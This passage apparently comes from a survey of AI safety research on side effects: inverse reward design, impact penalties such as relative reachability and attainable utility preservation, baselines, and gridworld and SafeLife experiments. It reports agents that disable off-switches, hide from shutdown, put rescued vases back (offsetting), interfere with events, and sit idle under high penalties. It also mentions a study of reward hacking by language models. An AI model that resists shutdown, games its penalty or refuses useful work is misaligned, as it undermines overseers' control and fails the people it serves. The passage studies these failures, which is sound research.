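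Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would also avoid. Suppose the robot assigns an unknown object a 90% chance of being worth 50 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. The average is 44, but the robot plans for the worst case, −10, so it goes around the object. Experience cannot correct this, because the robot never touches the object. Even if it did, it would observe only what happened, not how Alice valued the result.

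They propose that the robot use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. A robot that asks about the gold loses some time but doesn't have to give up the gold for ever. Pessimistic agents with mentors similarly combine caution with advice.

### What the prior must include

The training world contains no evidence about lava, so the robot's beliefs about it come entirely from the prior. AIXI also had to rely on its prior to compare two programs whose predictions differed only after the anvil fell. In the example above, the detour is worthwhile only if the lava penalty is more than 7 points. If the prior allows lava weights only between −5 and 5, the worst-case planner drives straight through the lava.

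A wide enough prior may still fail if the sample is small. If 5% of the prior probability lies below −7, a sample of 20 rewards has a 36% chance of missing that region, and a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) connects the method to Value-at-Risk, a financial measure based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes. The worst of 20 samples lies around the 5th percentile and the worst of 100 around the 1st, so a larger sample makes the robot more cautious.

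The candidate rewards must also be able to score lava separately from other terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method would probably fail if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. With one weight per colour, the target's score must equal the score for grass plus the score for lava. Any reward that gives the target 1 and grass −0.2 must then give lava 1.2, which is more than the target. Caution doesn't help here, because every candidate that scores the familiar terrain correctly gives lava the same wrong score.

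A NIPS reviewer asked what to do about the prior and added that there would be no universal answer. The paper states only that IRD is unlikely to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. If the training map had contained lava and Alice had failed to notice the robot crossing it, IRD would treat her written reward as evidence that lava is acceptable.

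### Asking about situations the designer did not consider

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea of asking the designer questions. In its example, Alice trains a program to buy plane tickets. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights. Later the program buys a cheaper overnight flight that she would have paid $3 more to avoid. IRD would infer only that the nonstop flight was the best in training, so her view of overnight flights would remain unknown.

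In the new method, the program asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would result in a $6 overnight flight and the other in an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but she prefers the daytime flight, so avoiding a night in the air must be worth more than $2 to her. The program selects questions whose answers it cannot predict but which Alice could answer confidently if she knew her own preferences. Comparing five rewards in pairs can reveal any of 120 orderings, so it also provides more information than picking the best one, which has only 5 possible outcomes.

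Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight shopping and on a grid with hot and cold objects. After as few as five small, randomly chosen questions, the program did better in new environments than with the original IRD. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones improved the results substantially. The program planned with the average reward, which is less dangerous once the answers have removed most of the uncertainty.

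These questions worked because some of the training flights were overnight. In a world without lava, candidates A and B produce the same behaviour, so Alice has no basis for choosing between them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) therefore has the program propose new environments to the designer, choosing those that should most reduce its uncertainty. On a map with lava, A leads the robot across the lava and B leads it around, so Alice's response distinguishes between them.

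*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a related idea to learning from demonstrations. Its method selects the environment in which the current estimate of the reward is expected to do worst. In the earlier example, a robot that uses the average of A and B crosses the lava. It loses nothing if A is true and 3 points if B is true, so its expected regret is 1.5. The expected regret on the original training map is zero, so the program would select the lava map for a demonstration. Once the expected regret is zero even in the worst environment, the average reward is guaranteed to be optimal in every environment the program could have selected, but this guarantee does not cover lava if nobody included it among those environments.

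A 2023 project, *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, updates the probabilities using batches of test data and uses them to plan risk-aversely. The calculation can then include new terrain once the robot encounters it after deployment, so Alice does not have to think of it in advance.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis proves that, under general conditions, optimising any fixed objective that leaves out something people care about eventually causes arbitrarily large losses. Its two theoretical solutions are to keep updating the objective and to limit the agent's impact on the world. Designers can penalise impact without guessing the true reward. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) generate such a penalty automatically from the agent's ability to complete other tasks later.

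## A vase, a conveyor belt and penalties for impact

Inverse reward design protects a robot only from harms that its prior allows for. An impact penalty requires less foresight because it lowers the agent's reward whenever the agent changes the world in any way, so the designer does not have to list the vase, the lava or the stairs. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews such proposals and describes their aim as an agent that does its task and nothing else. It adds that low impact is hard to define formally, especially in a form that a program can use.

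### An AI that leaves the world alone

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a far more powerful system in mind than a delivery robot. An AI with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the internet. If its goal were to cure a woman's cancer, it might kill her, since that also destroys the cancer cells. A designer can add prohibitions, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed that the AI should instead maximise

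U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the impact penalty, and μ is the weight on that penalty. The task score has an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, but the penalty has no limit, so a high score can't make up for an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. They make this a real possibility by sending the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal. If X means that the signal arrives and ¬X means that it does not, the AI has a low impact when the future given X resembles the future given ¬X.

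No AI could meet this standard exactly, because moving a single atom changes the future. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One candidate for the penalty is

R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

where V is a combination of values for all these quantities, and the maximum is over all combinations. The quantities do not have to be important in themselves. The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Because the formula compares probabilities, it also excuses effects that the AI could not have predicted. For example, an AI might serve apricots instead of biscuits to a capricious voter, who then decides a close election. The effect is large, but any small event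 could have had it.

Another of their candidates uses a large set of utility functions, each scoring the world by a different standard. The AI has a low impact if switching it on barely changes the expected score under any of them. Later researchers built a practical penalty on a similar idea.

An AI penalized for impact may also refuse useful work, because useful work changes the world. For example, it will not help deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest giving the job to two AIs, each of which calculates one of the two coordinates needed to aim a laser. Each AI is designed to consider only the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the second coordinate is missing and the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has almost no impact. Both AIs therefore supply one, and the laser hits the asteroid. This fails if the AIs can notice each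 other.

The AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, which Armstrong and Levinstein list as one of the unsolved problems. They worried that an AI might modify the part of itself that makes the estimates. Even if it does not, a harm that the AI fails to foresee adds nothing to R.

### A box in the corner

Researchers could not test a superintelligent AI, so they used small simulated worlds, each a grid of a few dozen cells. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of these worlds covering eight safety problems. Each world has a reward function and a performance function. The agent never observes the performance function, which scores how well it does what the designers wanted. In some of the worlds the two functions differ, which reproduces the reward gap on a small scale.

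In the side-effects world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. A box blocks the way. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it will stay permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right, where the agent can push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, reports that the short path has a reward of 45 but a performance of 35, while the long path scores 43 on both.

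Leike and colleagues trained two deep learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back. The designers could have included the 10-point penalty in the reward, but they wanted a general method that would also work for side effects nobody had anticipated. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same worlds to test language models. It presents each world as text and gives the model the grid and the available actions, but doesn't describe the rewards or what counts as safe.

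### What a broken vase costs

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separated two choices that earlier proposals had made together. The agent's total reward for a step is

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has reached, and β is the weight of the penalty. The *baseline* s′ is the state with which the agent compares s. The *deviation measure* d is the rule for calculating how far apart the two are.

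A strict rule against irreversible changes would stop an agent from making an omelette, however large the reward, because breaking eggs is irreversible. With a penalty instead, the agent breaks the eggs if the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but still walks around a vase when the detour takes only a little longer.

The simplest deviation measure is *unreachability*, which depends on how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change raises it to its maximum of 1, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In the side-effects world, the agent cannot fully undo even the careful push, because it ends up on the wrong side of the box after pushing it back. Both paths therefore get the full penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

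*Relative reachability* instead considers every state x that the world could be in:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

N is the number of states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 otherwise. In the *discounted* version, R shrinks with each step the agent needs to get there. The penalty is the average, over all states, of how much less reachable each one is than it would be from the baseline. Because of the max, states that have become easier to reach do not offset states that have become harder to reach.

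Suppose the delivery robot moves between the depot, the hall and the customer's door, and a vase stands in the hall. The direct path breaks the vase, and going around the vase takes two more steps. Three places, each with the vase intact or broken, make six states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all six, since it could still break the vase later. After the vase breaks, the robot can never reach the three states with an intact vase, so the deviation is 3/6 = 0.5. If β is 0.2 and the penalty applies once, breaking the vase lowers the robot's total reward by 0.1. The two extra steps lower it by only 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, so the robot goes around. It would do the same for any β above 0.08.

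Adding a second vase to the hall brings the number of states to twelve. Breaking one vase puts six of them out of reach and breaking both puts nine out of reach, so the deviation rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Relative reachability therefore does respond to the amount of damage, but each further broken vase adds half as much as the one before, because it halves the number of states still within reach. After five broken vases the deviation is about 0.97, so breaking ninety-five more would add only about 0.03.

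The formula also weights every state equally, so breaking a paper cup beyond repair adds as much to the penalty as breaking an antique vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which the agent could learn from human feedback. That would make the penalty more accurate, but people would again have to tell the agent some of what matters.

### Keeping other goals attainable

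*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures impact by how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The paper's example is a factory robot whose designers will find and correct mistakes in its reward function. If the robot spills paint or breaks equipment, it becomes less able to pursue any goal that requires a clean floor or that equipment. The correct goal is probably one of these, so a robot that keeps many goals attainable will probably still be able to pursue the correct one once the designers have specified it.

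Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the one for its task. The agent learns a separate Q-value, Qᵢ(s,a), for each of them. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

penalty(s,a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

The agent then receives

R(s,a) − λ × penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Dividing by the total value of doing nothing keeps the penalty on a similar scale in different worlds, and λ plays the role of β.

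Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, whose Q-values are 10, 8 and 6 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the first value to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The penalty is 6, which is scaled to 0.25 by dividing it by 24, the sum of the three original values. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the robot's reward falls by about 0.17.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be sensible goals. Turner and colleagues used 30 reward functions that each gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. In the world with the box, five of these were enough to keep the agent from pushing the box into the corner. This suggests that very different goals tend to depend on the same options, at least in a small grid. AUP needs only a Q-function for each auxiliary reward, while relative reachability needs the distance between every pair of states, which is a million values in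 a world with 1,000 states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP from Q-values to other scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs.

The vertical bars in the formula mean that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If the robot picked up a key that raised its second and third values by 3 each, it would receive the same 0.17 penalty as for the vase. Turner and colleagues justify penalising gains by the need to correct the agent, even though a more capable robot could do its job better. Suppose the robot predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. Once it is off, it can pursue no goal at all. Compared with doing nothing, hiding therefore increases its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. If gains count too, hiding is one of the most heavily penalised things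 the robot can do. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also get in the way of changes that people want.

### Sushi, a vase and the choice of baseline

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with two conveyor belts.

The first belt, in a sushi restaurant, carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats the sushi when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal elsewhere in the room, and it can do so in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, in which the sushi is still on the belt. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent incurs a penalty for something the customer did. With this baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and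 colleagues call this *interference*, meaning that the agent prevents events it should leave alone. Agents using unreachability did not touch the sushi, but only because they could not return to the starting state whatever they did, so their penalty was always the same.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. This baseline causes a problem on the second belt, which carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation on every remaining step. If the penalty is 0.5 points per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 7.5 points by leaving the vase off the belt. It can avoid most of that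 penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. Agents in the experiment did this. Undoing one's own useful work to get closer to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

Some versions of the penalty count only losses and ignore travel time. In these versions, rescuing the vase adds no penalty for the agent to offset, because the agent could still put the vase back and let it break. With discounting, the rescue is penalized, because the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away than they would have been, and this extra distance counts as a loss.

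The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. With this baseline, the agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. It receives the penalty for rescuing the vase at the same time as the 50 points. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, and putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty.

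| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Agent rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | In most versions, agent puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase |

These results are for relative reachability and attainable utility. In the side-effects world, both measures kept the box out of the corner with every baseline, while unreachability failed with every baseline. The choice of baseline therefore caused interference and offsetting, while the choice of deviation measure determined whether the agent distinguished a small irreversible change from a large one.

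### Effects that arrive later

Penalising the agent only once for each change creates a loophole. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt. The vase is still intact at that moment, so the penalty is small. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on the latest step, so the breakage is part of the baseline and adds no penalty. To close the loophole, the agent can use simulations called *inaction rollouts* to compare what would follow, with and without its latest action, if it did nothing from then on.

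Turner and colleagues used an off-switch to test the importance of rollouts. The switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step the agent remains on, then with their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once has a value of 250. Doing nothing for one step has a value of 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although remaining on instead of shutting down is worth about 250. Simulating several steps of inaction brings the shutdown into the comparison and raises the penalty accordingly.

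They compared variants of AUP in five worlds. Three were those with the off-switch, the box and the vase on the belt. In another, the agent could bump into a person pacing across its path. In the last, it could block a pallet moving towards a person, and blocking the pallet counted as interference.

| Agent | Baseline | Changes that count | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP, with rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | None |
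| AUP without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Gains and losses | Disables the off-switch |
| AUP for losses only | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Disables the off-switch |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Inaction | Gains and losses | Puts the vase back |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disables the off-switch, blocks the pallet |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disables the off-switch, puts the vase back |
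| Ordinary Q-learning | None | None | Corners the box, bumps into the person, disables the off-switch |

The differences in the table reflect design choices more than the two methods themselves. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off-switch, while agents also penalized for gains did not. The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone in that case, probably because disabling it was irreversible.

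Rollouts do not solve every problem with delayed effects. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Once the door is open, the default outcome includes the broken vase. Closing the door would take an extra step without reducing the penalty, so the agent leaves it open and the vase breaks.

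Closing the door is a desirable form of offsetting, but the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline, which compares the house with one whose door was never opened. To stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt, the designer would reward it for every state in which the vase is intact, rather than for picking the vase up. This requires the designer to describe the task more carefully, but not to list side effects.

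The paper also formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the only reward is for avoiding side effects, it can score higher than it would by following the baseline policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no such incentive in a world without chance events. Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person enters the room and knocks over a vase on 10% of occasions. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and spare the vase on the others, so it must know what would have happened this time without it. A simulator can replay the same random events, but it is unclear how to do this in a real room.

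### Whether the penalty protects the robot

An impact penalty might also lead a robot to protect itself to some extent, although it is not designed for that. A broken robot can reach fewer places and pursue fewer goals, so a penalty for lost options should discourage the robot from destroying itself.

The delivery robot shows how strong this effect is if we add a fourth place, the foot of the stairs, where the robot lies broken after a fall. With the vase intact or broken, there are now eight states. A working robot in a hall with an intact vase can reach all of them, while a fallen robot can reach only the state it is in. A fall therefore has a deviation of 7/8, compared with 4/8 for breaking the vase, so the fall correctly gets the larger penalty.

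But at a weight of 0.2, the penalty for a fall is only 0.175, and the robot stops using the stairs only if that penalty exceeds 1.4, which requires a weight above 1.6. At that weight, the penalty for breaking a vase would be 0.8, as much as the robot's whole reward for a delivery by the safe route. No single weight gives a sensible penalty for both harms, because the formula counts the options the robot loses and not the cost of repairs or the danger to somebody on the landing.

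AUP has a different problem with death. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, no auxiliary reward is available after the episode ends, so any action that ends it brings all the auxiliary values to zero. The scaled penalty is then exactly λ, which is 0.67 by default. A fatal action receives this penalty, but so does reaching the goal. The agent therefore keeps 1 − 0.67 = 0.33 of its task reward when it reaches the goal, and with a λ above 1 it never finishes the task. If a fall and a delivery both end the episode, the penalty gives the robot almost no additional reason to prefer the delivery.

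Penalising gains as well as losses can even discourage the robot from saving itself. If a falling shelf is about to crush it, stepping aside preserves its ability to pursue every auxiliary reward. The formula penalises this just as it penalises disabling an off-switch, because in both cases the robot escapes an event that would have ended all its options. A formula that counts only losses penalises neither stepping aside nor resisting shutdown. To tell the two cases apart, the agent would need information about why it is about to stop working, which neither penalty includes.

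In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a related problem with using inaction as the baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road stopped acting at almost any moment, the car would crash. Spilling coffee in the car therefore carries no penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. For the same reason, a penalty on losses would not discourage the agent from causing a crash itself. Following the road would be a better baseline, but this is hard to define without referring to the task.

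All of this assumes that the agent already knows what a fall does. In the 2018 experiments, the agent builds its table of reachability from the transitions it has encountered. At the start, every state counts as unreachable from every other. The first time the robot lands at the foot of the stairs, the table contains no way out, so the penalty is high. But it would be just as high at the foot of a harmless ramp until the robot had driven back up. In either case, the Q-learning agent receives the penalty only after it has arrived. States the robot has never found a way to reach do not count toward the penalty, so destroying access to an unexplored room adds nothing to it.

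AUP depends in the same way on its auxiliary Q-values. If the entries for an untried route start at 0, the route appears to destroy all the robot's abilities. If they start at the values for doing nothing, the route appears to change nothing, so the penalty is zero. The robot's caution depends on the initial values the programmer chose, as it did with the fenced-off stairs.

Turner and colleagues state that they are concerned with the agent's behaviour after learning and leave mistakes during training to other methods. Their agent acts at random for 4,000 episodes to learn its auxiliary Q-values, and each reset puts back any box it has pushed into a corner. The agents in their table that use rollouts plan with perfect models of their worlds. Such an agent could avoid a fatal fall without ever having fallen, but only if somebody had already put the fall and its consequences into the model.

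Krakovna and colleagues likewise used a perfect model in 2018 to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. They also ignored the reward that an agent loses on its way to a state, so a room counts as fully within reach even if the robot must lose a lot of reward to get there. In the 2020 experiments, the agent learned the effects of doing nothing from experience, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where it had not yet tried doing nothing. A robot that has never waited on a conveyor belt would therefore assume that waiting there is safe. The 2020 paper concludes that methods for avoiding side effects only partly solve safe exploration, and vice versa. The fear model of Lipton and colleagues, for example, can keep an agent from damaging itself, but not from breaking vases that don't affect its reward.

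Two worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* involve harm to the agent itself. In one, a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island without touching the water. The agent receives its distance from the nearest water at every step. A2C and Rainbow both learned to reach the goal, but they did not use this information and entered the water more than 100 times while learning. If they had also had to learn a penalty for entering the water by trial and error, they would first have received it after the robot was already wet.

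In the other, the agent can drink a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points. The whisky is worth 5 points, but afterwards the agent acts at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the coin. Rainbow normally uses Q-learning, and that version kept drinking the whisky throughout training. A version that used Sarsa, which evaluates the policy the agent actually follows, learned to avoid it. Q-learning estimates what the agent could earn by acting perfectly from then on, and perfect actions would still lead straight to the coin after the whisky.

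Relative reachability and AUP make the same assumption, since both calculate what the agent could achieve with the best possible actions. They can register damage to a wheel, because a robot with a broken wheel cannot reach some places whatever actions it chooses. Damage to the part that chooses actions does not change those calculations, even after the agent has experienced it many times. Either penalty could still discourage the agent from emptying the flask, which it cannot refill, but the penalty would be just as high if the flask contained water.

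## Side-effect penalties in the larger worlds of SafeLife

Earlier tests placed boxes, vases and flasks in grids of a few dozen cells, small enough for a program to calculate which states each action would make unreachable. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presented much larger levels, where that calculation is impossible and damage can spread long after the agent has moved on. SafeLife is therefore a harder test of whether an impact penalty can prevent harm that nobody has described to the agent.

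### A board of living cells

SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. A square of four living cells is stable because each has three living neighbours. If one of the four disappears, the gap has three living neighbours, so it fills again at the next step. If two disappear, each remaining cell has only one living neighbour, so the pattern dies.

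The agent walks across the board and can create or destroy living cells next to it. In creation tasks, it earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue target area. In removal tasks, it earns 1 point for each red cell it destroys. Green patterns often lie among the targets and do not affect the reward. Some levels contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random. The cells around the agent stay frozen, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

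A separate score measures the damage. A program runs a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the episode lasted, then records the next 1,000 states. It also records 1,000 states of the real level after the agent has finished. From each set of states it makes a map of how often each cell was green, then calculates how much work it would take to turn one map into the other. Moving a living cell by one square counts as 0.20, moving it by five squares counts as 0.76, and adding or removing one counts as 1. Averaging over many states matters in levels with spawners, where two runs differ in detail even without an agent.

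Wainwright and Eckersley reserve this score for testing, because an agent that trained on it could simply learn to spare green cells.

### Agents without a safety incentive

Wainwright and Eckersley used PPO to train agents on the task reward alone. In removal levels without spawners, the agents completed 76% of the task on average and caused 27% of the maximum possible damage to green patterns. In creation levels without spawners, they completed 48% of the task and caused 35% of the maximum damage. Damage fell by 30% to 50% early in training, as the agents began to concentrate on their goals, but further improvement at the tasks made them no safer.

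In a third kind of level, the agent only had to reach an exit. It could walk through a yellow region, which would soon re-form, or through fragile green patterns, which would not. The green patterns were easier to cross, and the agents did 62% of the maximum possible damage to them.

The researchers also tried a simple penalty in which the agent lost λ points for each cell that changed from its starting state and regained them if the cell returned to that state. In removal levels without spawners, a λ of 1 lowered the damage from 27% to 19% but also lowered task performance from 76% to 70%. With spawners, the penalty caused the same interference as on the sushi belt, on a larger scale. Every new yellow cell counted as a change, so the agents destroyed the spawners. At a λ of 0.5, disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 9% to 91%, while damage to the green ones fell only from 28% to 23%.

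### One number in place of every state

A SafeLife test board has 26 × 26 cells, so there are 2^676, or about 10^203, ways for its cells to be alive or dead. That is far too many for the tables used by relative reachability and the first version of attainable utility preservation (AUP). In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) replaced the tables with neural networks and used a single auxiliary reward. Their method has four stages.

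1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps while a program stores pictures of the game.
2. An *autoencoder* trains on the pictures. One half of it, the encoder, compresses each picture into a single number, and the other half tries to rebuild the picture from that number.
3. The encoder's number becomes the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learns Q-values for it.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trains on the task with a penalty based on these Q-values, which no longer change.

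The penalty is again the change in the auxiliary Q-value compared with doing nothing, multiplied by a weight λ that rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nobody chose what the encoder's number should represent. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the best attainable score under many different rewards, so almost any one of them can be used to detect the damage. If so, adding auxiliary rewards should not hurt performance, but agents with four or eight of them did poorly, and the researchers had no explanation for this.

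They also proved that AUP is lenient towards changes that the agent can easily undo. Suppose the agent can get from state s to state s′ in k steps or fewer, and back again as quickly. Starting from s, it could always go to s′ first and continue from there, so it would lose at most k steps of reward and some value through the delay. For any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the best attainable values V therefore satisfy

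| V(s) − V(s′) | ≤ (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With the experiment's γ of 0.97, pushing a crate that the agent could push back within five steps changes the value by at most 4.7, while an irreversible change can alter it by up to 33. These are only upper limits, and even permanent damage adds nothing to the penalty if the one auxiliary reward happens not to depend on it.

### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four alternatives. Two of them, PPO and DQN, had no penalty, and PPO is the reference in the table below. The third was AUP with the encoder replaced by a *random projection*, a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture. The fourth used the penalty for changing cells from their starting state.

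| Task | AUP | Random projection | Starting-state penalty | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | Slightly more reward, 28% of the side effects | Less reward than AUP, side effects like DQN's | Less reward than AUP, few side effects | Slow to learn, finally more reward than AUP |
| Removal | Similar reward, 75% of the side effects | Similar reward and side effects | Less reward, far fewer side effects than AUP | Similar reward |
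| Creation, more green cells | Less reward, 63% of the side effects | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Less reward and fewer side effects than AUP | More reward than AUP |
| Creation, with spawners | 111% of the reward, 39% of the side effects | Same reward as AUP, 52% of the side effects | Usually no reward | Very little reward |

AUP did best with spawners, where the starting-state penalty was useless. In the removal task, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, and the starting-state penalty prevented much more. That task has no spawners, so the agent causes nearly every change to a green cell, and a penalty for any change closely approximates the hidden score.

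The figures also depend on the levels. Turner and colleagues tested each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. In a separate experiment with the same settings and the easier creation task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 28%. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although even AUP's worst settings caused fewer than PPO.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safe agent and penalises other agents when their choices differ from the safe agent's. This method matched the results of penalties designed for particular tasks, and one safe agent could guide agents on several tasks. But the safe agent learns from SafeLife's own side-effect signal, and no such signal exists for a harm that the designers have not thought of.

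### Choosing λ without seeing the harm

These scores are averages over simulated levels. To use them as a bound on risk, a designer would need to know how much damage could remain in an environment where nobody measures side effects. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, examined the design choices that make this difficult, including the weight λ.

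Designers often start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes its task. Suppose an agent is both useful and safe only when λ is between 0.32 and 0.38. A designer who moves in steps of 0.1 will see an idle agent at 0.4 and an unsafe one at 0.3. Smaller steps would find the safe range, but the designer doesn't know how small they must be. In SafeLife, AUP worked with a final λ of 0.1, but the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at higher settings.

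Turner and colleagues could recognise good settings for AUP because they could measure the side effects. They tuned it on the easier creation task and used the same settings for the others. With AUP, 28% of PPO's side effects remained in the creation task and 75% in the removal task. AUP earned at least about as much task reward as PPO in both, so a designer who did not know which harm to look for would have judged it successful in both.

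In their 2020 work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest penalty weight at which the agent could still complete its current task. This rule does not require seeing the harm, but it also does not show how much harm the agent will still cause. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use to hold the long-run rate of violations at a target, though an average rate does not limit the damage from a single irreversible event.

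### Inaction, chaos and delay

Inaction is an unsafe baseline for a car, as in the example of the winding road. Measuring from the start of the episode does not solve this if the agent takes over from a human driver when the car is at full speed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an expert could write a safe default policy, but they consider this slow and not always feasible.

Chaotic worlds cause a different problem, because one step to the left can change the details of everything that follows. Every action then looks very different from doing nothing, and a high λ keeps the agent from moving. A λ low enough to permit ordinary movement may also permit serious damage, because the penalty does not distinguish a slightly different breeze from a hurricane. A more capable agent has more trouble with this because it predicts more of the differences.

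Lindner and colleagues propose returning to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities, in which chance events that would have happened anyway largely cancel out. SafeLife's damage score does something similar with its 1,000 recorded states, but it relies on a perfect copy of the level.

Delayed harm is also easy to underestimate. The SafeLife version of AUP has no inaction rollouts and depends on its Q-values to reflect later effects. With a γ of 0.97, a loss that begins 100 steps from now counts about 5% as much as an immediate one. Rollouts would extend the comparison to later steps, but they assume the agent does nothing after its current action. In the simulation, an agent that jumps could not prepare for its landing, so a safe jump would look like a fall. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating the agent's actual policy instead.

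Schimpf and Fluri raise a more basic objection in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*. Outside games, an agent sees only part of the state of the world, and its prediction errors grow with each simulated step. They doubt that any long rollout could be accurate enough, even for an agent with perfect knowledge of human values.

### A low impact score with a bad outcome

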